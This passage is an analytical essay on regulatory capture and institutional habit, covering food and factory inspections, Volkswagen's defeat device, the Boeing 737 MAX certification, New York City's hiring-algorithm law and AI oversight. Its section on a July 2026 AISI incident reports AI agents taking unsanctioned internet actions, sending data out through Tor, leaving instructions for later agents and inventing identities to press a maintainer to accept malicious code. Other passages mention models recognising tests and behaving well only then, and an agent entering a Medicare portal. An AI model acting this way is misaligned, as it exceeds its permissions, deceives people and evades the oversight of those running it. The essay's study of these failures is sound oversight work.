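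The 57% figure is based on few cases. An online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits. The study also used existing records rather than an experiment. The FDA may already have had reason to worry about plants that saw the same investigator three times in seven years, and those plants might have had more recalls anyway. The second-visit figure is less striking but more reliable, and it agrees with the Florida result, which came from a different industry and used a different measure. Both teams suggested rotating inspectors.

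### What the order and timing of visits change

An inspector's schedule also affects inspection results. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so differences in inspectors' strictness or establishments' cleanliness do not fully explain their results.

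| Circumstances of the visit | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each inspection already done that day | 3.15% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.07% fewer |
| Inspector has inspected this establishment before | 11% fewer |
| Each violation cited at the previous establishment | 1.51% more |
| Previous establishment had clearly got worse | 8% more |

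The 11% in the third row supports Jin and Lee's finding. Ibanez and Toffel attribute the first two rows to fatigue and the wish to get home. They found no meaningful sign that inspectors were saving the easy kitchens for the end of the day. The last two rows suggest that a bad kitchen makes an inspector more suspicious of the next one. A kitchen that had improved did not make the inspector less suspicious.

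These effects are small. An average inspection produced about 2.4 citations, and each earlier visit that day reduced that number by less than 0.1. Ibanez and Toffel scaled this up to about 74,000 missed violations a year across the United States, assuming that inspectors visit a million establishments once a year and that the sample is typical, though three-quarters of it came from one Illinois county. They also assumed that inspectors never cite violations that do not exist, which the inspectors they interviewed confirmed. The finishing-time result is the weakest, because it stops being statistically significant under a finer adjustment for the hour of the day. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if agencies removed the two schedule effects and doubled the carry-over from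 one visit to the next.

If there is an institutional habit here, it lies in how the agency schedules inspections, not in the inspectors' tiredness. The health departments in the study told inspectors to group their visits by location, which is a reasonable way to save travel time. But an agency that does this for years without asking how the order of visits affects the results has stopped examining its method.

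There seems to be no comparable study of people who evaluate AI models. Scoring software does not get tired, but a person reading their fortieth transcript of the afternoon might. An evaluator who has tested four generations of one company's models may also scrutinize the fifth less because they know the earlier ones so well. Both are guesses based on studies of restaurant and factory inspections, and an institute could check them with little extra work by giving some transcripts to a second reader.

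### Passing only the test

If a company knows exactly how an agency will test its product, it can prepare for the test and nothing else. For decades, regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed, published pattern of speeds. This made the results easy to compare, but it also made the test easy for a computer to recognise. According to the notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the company's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the car used its emission controls fully. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

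Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving diesel cars fitted with portable instruments on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work. The researchers reported their results in 2014, the EPA and California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year.

The EPA must have known this was possible. In 1998 it had settled with seven makers of diesel truck engines that passed the laboratory test but polluted more on the highway. Regulators then began testing trucks on the road, but the EPA kept relying mainly on the laboratory for cars. This looks like a competency trap, since the laboratory test was precise, familiar and backed by decades of comparable results, while portable instruments were newer and gave messier results. That explanation is less convincing for Europe,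 where the European Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, so officials had already tried the better method. The long delay before road tests became compulsory was probably due more to negotiations with governments and carmakers.

In van der Heijden's salmonella example, the rules allowed food producers to retest a batch until it passed, so they needed no such software. FDA inspectors found that the company behind that outbreak, the Peanut Corporation of America, had shipped products about a dozen times after they first tested positive for salmonella and later tested negative. A jury also convicted its chief executive of fraud, so the rules were not the only problem. But an inspector who looked only at the final certificate for each of those batches would have found it in order.

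AI developers have a similar choice over which results to report. A company could test whether its model helps people attack computer networks, using ten combinations of instructions and tools, and report only the combination in which the model helped least. Every number would be true, but a regulator could not judge the result without knowing how many combinations the company had tried and how the model did in the others.

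### How AI evaluations go stale

A fixed evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a model solves 40 of 100 security puzzles, it scores 40%. This score measures only how that model did on those puzzles, with a particular set of tools, a time limit and a number of attempts. An official who concludes that the model could not break into a hospital's network is also assuming that the puzzles are no harder than breaking into that network. That assumption may have been sound when the staff chose the puzzles. It needs checking again whenever models or hospitals change, but the test will keep producing scores even if nobody checks.

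The score also loses its value when models get close to the maximum. When researchers released MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in 2020, the best version of GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly. By 2024, the leading models were close to 90%, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors. Much of the remaining difference between good models could therefore come from mistakes in the exam. Safety tests have the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had saturated the company's existing cyber evaluations, meaning that it scored too highly for them to track further progress.

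Models can also recognise tests, as *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found. A model could therefore behave well only during a test, even if no engineer designed it to.

An office has a good reason to keep an old test, because results from 2024 and 2026 are comparable only if the test is the same. It can run a harder test alongside the old one. It falls into the competency trap when it relies on the old test alone because that test is ready to use, while the harder one would take months to build and give confusing results at first.

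### Checking that a safety framework exists

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU and California have made these frameworks central to their oversight. Providers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework and give it to the AI Office. They also submit a report on each of their most capable models, with evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, review it every year and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

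Both leave much of the content to the developer, including the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. This is sensible because a detailed rule could be out of date within a year, but it makes the official's job harder. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that gives "substantial help" to an inexperienced person trying to make a biological weapon. An official with a checklist can confirm that the framework names the danger, sets a threshold and makes a senior manager responsible. It takes much longer to find out what test result would count as substantial help, whether the developer ran the test with the model's safeguards switched off, and how close the last model came to the threshold. An official with six frameworks to review by the end of the month may only have time for the checklist.

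Florida's handheld device was also a checklist, and it helped inspectors find more violations. Its items required inspectors to look at the kitchen, whereas a regulator can complete a checklist for safety frameworks without looking at a model.

Reading the documents is still worthwhile. Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about its models' risks, so a published promise has some force. Outsiders can also compare the promise with what the company does. In the EU, the Code generally expects providers to involve outside evaluators, and the AI Office can run its own evaluations. Neither California nor the AI Office yet has enough of a public record to show whether its reviews go beyond the paperwork.

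### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is an early example of a regulator that struggled to get beyond what companies disclosed. It enforces Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using such software must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. The audit checks how the software's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity.

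New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

The department relied mainly on complaints and did little to look for violations itself. Complaints work reasonably well against a shop that overcharges, because the customer can see the bill. But rejected applicants often do not know that software screened them, as the comptroller noted in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that illegally fails to tell applicants about the software therefore also keeps them from complaining. Even applicants who suspected a violation could have trouble reporting it. When the auditors tested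 the city's 311 helpline, most of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the department.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors who looked at the same companies found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors also found that the department had not used the technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

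A weak law explains part of this. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer first decides whether its tool qualifies. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found only 18 had posted bias audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them. For the same reason, the comptroller's 17 cases are only potential violations.

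But the auditors worked with the same law and companies as the department, so the law does not explain why they found so much more. They may have spent more time on each company, in which case money could be part of the reason. The department's failure to use the technical help available is better evidence of habit, since asking another city office for advice takes little effort. The department may have carried over a complaint-led method from its older consumer work without asking whether it suited hidden software. However, the law had been in force for only two years when the audit period ended, and an agency still learning a new job can make the same mistakes as one following old habits. The department told the comptroller that it would adopt most of his recommendations. If it does and auditors still find much more than it does, the case for habit will be stronger.

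A later report by the comptroller on the city's own use of AI also raised the issue of self-reporting. According to City & State (2026), the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. A spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation replied that its latest annual list documented a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies were reporting more fully or only that they had bought more software. In either case, the list would not show which tools they had left out.

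### AISI's tests with live internet access

Britain's AISI has far more technical expertise than a city consumer department, but in July 2026 it discovered a problem with its own routine while testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models through 122 attempts. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. Both were standard in its cyber tests, which were meant to measure the most a model could do.

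In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases this had depended on people being vigilant.

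The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. General security monitoring had caught behaviour that another routine had allowed. Monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked might have stopped them up to three days earlier, but AISI had none.

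AISI's account of the internet access closely matches the usual description of an institutional habit. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the staff knew how to restrict access, but the old practice had survived in one kind of test.

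AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within its limits. That was an ordinary mistake, and some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI said it had not anticipated such severe behaviour, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported. It does not yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

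GlobalCapital's editorial *The UK needs better AI governance* blames a lack of legislation. It notes that a forum of four other British regulators had warned in March that AI agents might collude secretly and on a large scale. The lack of legislation is a fair criticism of how Britain governs companies, but AISI did not need a new law to change the network settings on its own machines. The warning is more relevant to whether the behaviour was foreseeable. It was mostly about agents in competitive markets such as trading, so it was a reason to think harder about what agents might do together, but hardly a prediction of fake identities on a software site.

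Habit therefore explains this case better than it explains New York's, although most of the evidence comes from AISI itself. The institute plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It says that staff will now have to justify internet access each time, and that it will monitor tests as they run and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds any, the risk became unacceptable earlier than AISI realised.

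## How regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee

AISI could trace what went wrong in its July tests because it ran them itself and kept the logs. Regulators are rarely in that position. The company usually owns the product and the records and employs the people who understand both, so the regulator has to rely on the company for access and information.

A regulator can depend on a company for information, access or technical judgement. An official depends on the company for information if she learns about faults only when it tells her. She depends on it for access if she knows what to test but cannot get hold of the product. If she has the product and the test results but cannot tell whether the results are good enough, she depends on the company's engineers for technical judgement. An office may depend on companies in only some of these ways. AISI, for instance, has the technical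 judgement but no guaranteed access.

### Information capture

An agency can lose control of a decision because it receives too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this "information capture". American agencies must consider everything people send them about a proposed rule. The law doesn't limit how much people can send, and anyone affected can sue if the agency overlooks an important point. A company is therefore safest sending everything it has.

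Public interest groups often cannot afford experts to read everything companies submit, so they drop out of the process. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which parts mattered. Its staff face a deadline, thousands of pages from industry, and a threat of legal action that also comes mostly from industry. Wagner thinks even officials who believe in their agency's mission may be relieved to let the industry draft the rule.

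In older theories of capture, companies win officials over with money or the promise of jobs, and in cultural capture they do so through shared identity and status. Information capture requires none of these incentives or social ties, and Wagner argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist or companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

Wagner and her colleagues later studied the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution for over 100 industries. According to *Rulemaking in the Shade*, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency before each rule was proposed, and public interest groups had 0.7. Industry sent about 81% of the formal comments, and public interest groups sent 4%. Changes to the final rules favoured industry by four to one.

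The enormous imbalance in contacts does not prove that industry got rules it should not have had. Factory owners have information about their chimneys that the EPA needs, and some of the changes may have corrected real mistakes. Industry also sent about 20 times as many comments as public interest groups but won only four times as many changes, so the agency did not simply make changes in proportion to the number of comments.

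AI regulators could face the same problem. A developer's safety report on a single frontier model often runs to more than a hundred pages, and the EU AI Office receives such reports from several companies. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns of information capture in AI and extends the term to companies that share only selected evidence. For now, selective sharing looks like the greater danger, because few outsiders comment on model reports anyway and the office cannot easily tell which tests a developer has left out.

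### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

An agency may have all the relevant information and still be unable to judge it. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argued that this is normally true of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. According to the paper, the FAA mostly assesses the people who build aircraft, although it appears to assess the aircraft themselves.

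One of his examples is a test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. The bird is supposed to hit the engine's most vulnerable point at the most damaging speed. The FAA chose 200 knots, but critics wanted 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a slower bird puts more stress on the fan blades because each blade cuts a heavier slice of it, but the pilots' union doubted this. Settling the speed for this one engine test takes engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists.

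Downer concluded that written rules cannot settle such questions. Answering them takes tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down, and most of the people who have it work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore relies on delegation, which means letting the company, or someone the company pays, do part of the checking. For decades, the FAA has appointed experienced engineers at the manufacturers to approve work on its behalf.

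The FAA delegated more regulatory work as aircraft became more complex. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of engineers doing this delegated work rose by 330%, while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31%. In 1993, congressional auditors estimated that these engineers carried out 90–95% of the regulatory work. The FAA had delegated nearly all the certification of one flight management system on the Boeing 747-400 because its own staff did not know the system well enough to say how to test it.

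Downer thinks the FAA is still useful because its staff talk to engineers constantly and learn who is careful, who cuts corners, and which designs worry their colleagues. He calls this "second-order" regulation. The FAA can't answer the technical question of whether software is safe, so it answers a social one instead, whether the engineers are competent and honest.

This explains well why regulators delegate, but it's a less convincing reason to be content with the result. If worried engineers keep quiet or the FAA talks to the wrong ones, second-order regulation fails without anyone noticing. Downer admitted that the engineer who built a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. He also noted that insiders can define a problem too narrowly. The FAA treated a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, which made it hard to argue for smoke hoods and other equipment that helps people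 survive a crash.

### How the FAA certified the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

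By then delegation had changed. Since 2009, Boeing had run an in-house unit with authority to approve work on the FAA's behalf. Its members reported to Boeing managers, whereas earlier appointees had dealt with the FAA directly. This probably weakened the informal contact that Downer thought made the arrangement work.

The FAA and Boeing decided between 2012 and 2014 which parts of the 737 MAX certification each would handle, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of a system on the previous 737, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

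Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful. It had designed the software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but extended it to low speeds after flight tests. It also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it because they flew the aircraft. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment said he was unaware of the change when he recommended letting Boeing take over its approval, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

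Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. This assumption determined how strict the safety requirements were. A failure that mainly adds to the crew's workload counts as "major" and is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that would destroy the aircraft counts as "catastrophic". It must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

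Boeing could let MCAS rely on one sensor only if a false activation in normal flight was rated no worse than "major", and that rating assumed that pilots would always respond in time. The lower rating also let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. As early as 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA did not state its assumptions about pilots' reactions, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

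Boeing wanted 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money. The FAA approved a training plan that did not cover how to respond to MCAS, according to AIN (2020). It also let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilot manuals. The official who approved the removal told investigators that they had done so without being informed of the more powerful version of MCAS.

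On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control only after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them which switches to use. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft without that help. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. None of the three crews handled the fault in the way Boeing had assumed.

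Even after the first crash, the FAA still assumed that pilots would respond correctly if MCAS malfunctioned. In December 2018, its analysts assumed that 99 crews in 100 would do so now that the FAA had warned them, and still estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

### What the investigators concluded

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". But staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced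 the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The agency therefore seems to have had the same weakness after the crashes.

In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that the members of Boeing's approval unit were not independent enough.

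Deception was also part of the cause, and a company that lies can fool even a regulator with excellent habits. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them, the only person to stand trial, in 2022.

Deception explains only part of the failure. The FAA's test pilots knew how powerful MCAS had become, but the agency had no reliable way to get that knowledge to the engineers and training officials who needed it. Its staff had also come to rely on Boeing to tell them when a change was important. This reliance was an institutional habit. The inspector general found that everyone had followed the process, which makes the habit more worrying because the process would have produced the same result with different staff.

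The case also limits how far Downer's argument excuses the FAA. The FAA (2022) later listed the faults in MCAS, including its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. An experienced safety engineer could have seen the danger in that combination from an accurate description, without having spent years inside Boeing. The FAA lacked information at least as much as judgement, and it could have asked for that information.

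### FAA oversight since 2024

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed it during manufacture and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. This production fault was unrelated to MCAS, but it raised the question of whether the FAA had become better at checking Boeing.

FAA administrator Mike Whitaker told the Senate in June 2024 that his agency had been "too hands off" and had focused on auditing paperwork when it should have done more inspections. In October, the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, but it also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct a repeated problem with its records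 of removed parts.

In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes found that Boeing had reorganised its approval unit in ways that made it harder for managers to interfere with members' decisions. Managers could still retaliate against members through pay or layoffs, however.

By June 2026, the FAA had completed 12 of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021. The two still open were among the most relevant to MCAS: updating the rule on how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards, and improving the procedures of the group that had approved the training and manuals. Rewriting an aviation rule is slow, but five years is a long time to leave these gaps.

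The FAA now delegates only some of the final safety checks on new MAX aircraft to Boeing. It took over all of these checks from the company in 2019, and in September 2025 the two began doing them in alternate weeks. Because both inspect similar aircraft, the FAA can compare the results, which it could not do when Boeing did all the checks.

### The case for delegation

In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to stop delegating and do all the work itself. He was defending his agency, so the figures may be too high, but even half as many employees would be hard to recruit. Many of the best candidates already work for Boeing and its suppliers, and they would lose touch with new designs once they left.

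Manufacturers also have strong reasons to build safe aircraft. Downer describes how crashes ruined the reputation of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s. Airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. American aviation was extremely safe during the decades in which delegation grew. That record makes it difficult to argue that delegation is reckless in itself, though it does not prove that delegation was responsible for the safety.

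These arguments are weaker for AI. Passengers can see a crash, and investigators can usually find its cause, but people may never learn that a chatbot's bad advice harmed them. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argued that experts can know how reliable airliners are in a way they cannot for nuclear reactors, partly because airliners fly millions of hours with designs that change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, so a team's good record with the last model is weaker evidence about the next one.

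### What AISI could lose by criticising a company

AISI has its own testers, so it has less need to rely on companies' technical judgement, but it depends heavily on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving AISI a legal right to see models would require legislation.

A company that resented criticism could limit AISI's access without ending it. It could hand over a model four days before release instead of four weeks, or refuse to switch off the filters that block misuse. AISI could still test the model after release, as any customer can, but that would be too late to affect the release. Its staff would also lose the early access to new models that attracts many of them to the job.

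AISI lost access in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The episode shows how easily AISI can lose access and that a foreign government can cut it off. It is not evidence that companies punish criticism, because AISI did not lose access for criticising anyone.

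There is little sign that the risk has made AISI quieter. When it published test results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours such as Red and Purple, and reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their safeguards. By the end of that year, it was naming the models it tested before release. In its report on the July 2026 tests, AISI named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had misbehaved, although it placed most of the blame on itself.

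Companies also benefit from the arrangement. AISI's testers find weaknesses that a developer can fix before release, and the developer can tell customers that a government has examined its model. A developer that cut AISI off would lose both benefits and might encourage Parliament to make testing compulsory. AISI therefore has some bargaining power even though it lacks legal power.

AISI may still soften its wording before publication, which outsiders would not see. They could check for this by comparing its reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission. If AISI were consistently harsher about open-weight models with similar faults, its dependence on companies for access to closed models would be a likely reason. Its American counterpart, CAISI, published a very critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's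 open-weight models in 2025. But competition with China is one of CAISI's official priorities, so that report may have had nothing to do with access.

### Who writes the AI Act's technical standards

The EU depends on companies for technical judgement when it turns the AI Act's general requirements into detailed standards. The Commission gave this job to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are European countries' national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI consists largely of experts whose employers pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. This is not surprising, because companies have the relevant experience and can afford to send people to years of meetings.

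The committee missed its deadline of August 2025, but it had a difficult task. Members have to reach consensus, and could not simply copy the existing international AI standards, which mostly concern risks to the organisation using a system. The Act also protects people's fundamental rights, which engineers had little experience writing into a product standard.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* adds that standards bodies often have too little money for the work and that industry members have an incentive to keep the standards loose. It also blames a gap between the lawyers, who wrote that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, and the engineers, who wrote that it must be accurate and secure. Neither requirement specifies what a company should do if the most accurate system is one that people cannot effectively oversee.

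Just Security argues that companies are setting their own standards where none exist. Suppose a public agency buys software to detect benefit fraud, and no standard limits how many innocent people it may flag. The supplier decides that 4% is acceptable and records its reasons. If someone later sues, that record may be the only detailed account of what "accurate" means, so the judge starts from it and in effect judges the company by a standard the company wrote.

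This is plausible, but it is still a prediction for the AI Act. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, so no court has yet had to decide what they require. The standards may be ready before those duties apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts. For general-purpose models, the Commission appointed independent experts rather than companies to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, although the Code still lets developers set many of their own risk thresholds.

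Just Security proposes a useful test: whether a regulator can check a company against anything other than the company's own choices. A standard requiring that "the error rate shall be appropriate" fails this test even if every committee member is independent, while one that sets a maximum error rate and specifies how to measure it passes even if company engineers wrote most of it. Who drafts a standard therefore matters less than how much it lets companies decide for themselves, though companies have good reason to draft standards that let them decide a lot.

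### When the company reports the incident

A government can depend on a company to learn what has happened to the government's own systems. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it from OpenAI. CNN reported the story on 23 September.

Judging OpenAI's conduct also requires knowing when it discovered the access. If it found out in June and waited until September to tell the government, it left officials unaware of a serious problem for most of the summer. If it found out in September and told them within days, it behaved well, and the failure was that nobody had been watching the agent. The evidence for that date is in OpenAI's logs and messages, so the government needs the company's cooperation to establish whether it reported the access late.

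Until officials know about an intrusion, they cannot repair the weakness, check whether anyone else has used it, or warn people whose records it may have exposed. Computer logs that would help them may expire in the meantime. Australia's privacy law generally makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a serious breach, but that organisation cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

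Reporting laws for AI developers only partly help. In California and New York, the time limit for reporting starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly may discover incidents late or never, so it has less to report than a careful competitor. An official who counts reports could easily conclude that the careless company is safer.

The Australian government owned the portal, so its security staff could have looked for unusual activity. But an AI agent that signs in and clicks through pages can look much like a person, and the portal's records may not show who was running it. Governments could ask developers to make their agents identify themselves to websites, so that a site's owner could find out what an agent had done without waiting for the developer to report it.

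## How shared identity, status and careers shape regulators' judgement

Full access to a company's records would not help regulators much if they interpreted those records using the company's assumptions. An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to treat it leniently. Another official may be just as lenient without expecting any reward, because they admire the company's engineers or have shared an office with them for years.

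### Capture through money and jobs

Most theories of regulatory capture start from material interest. Bribery is the crudest form, but others are legal. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises, firms may fund legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.

The law professor James Kwak (2014) discusses all of these in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, his study of American bank regulators before the 2008 crisis. He calls the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, perhaps the worst offender. The agency seems to have attracted fee-paying banks by promising to be lenient. It even let one of them, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital, which made the bank look stronger than it was and spared it extra restrictions from another regulator.

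Kwak thinks material interest only partly explains why several agencies gave banks much of what they wanted for two decades. Many of the agencies' officials seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. He proposed that banks had also influenced these officials' beliefs through cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships.

### Identity

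People tend to trust members of their own group, even when the group is meaningless. Kwak cites an experiment by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li in which participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, and were more willing to reward them and less willing to punish them. A regulator who thinks of bankers as her own kind of people may be more willing to believe them.

Before the crisis, none of the four main federal bank regulators had consumer protection as its main job, so people rarely joined them to do that. Kwak argues that their staff saw themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system, or identified with bankers. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, Citibank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank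 had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

An official who saw herself as a steward of efficient markets would be open to the argument that one set of rules makes credit cheaper. One who saw herself as a defender of borrowers would be warier of it, even if both wanted borrowers to be better off.

Kwak gives an example from 2010, after the crisis, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he assumed was from the new agency. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that they worked for the bank's usual regulator.

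### Status

People also defer to those of high status, often on matters unrelated to how they earned it. In an experiment by Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel, participants took a trivia quiz, and the researchers then named some of them "stars", more or less at random. The participants thought the stars had done well in the quiz, and other players offered them more money in a bargaining game.

Bankers had money and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had academic prestige. International rules at the time treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was to let banks calculate their own risks with statistical models of potential losses. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between a crude rule and a largely untested method that famous economists supported. Kwak admits that academic support can be a valid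 sign that a theory is correct, so an official who trusted the economists may have been acting sensibly.

### Relationships

People care what those they deal with regularly think of them. In a trust game run by Steven Tadelis, participants were less likely to cooperate when their partners could not see what they had done. Pairs changed at random, so participants had little reason to build a reputation and probably cooperated to avoid embarrassment. Similarly, a study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the productivity of the colleague working behind her, but only if the two often shared shifts.

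Kwak offers less evidence from banking on this point, and most of it dates from after the crisis. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who headed the US derivatives regulator, said his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, probably over 90% of them with large institutions or corporations.

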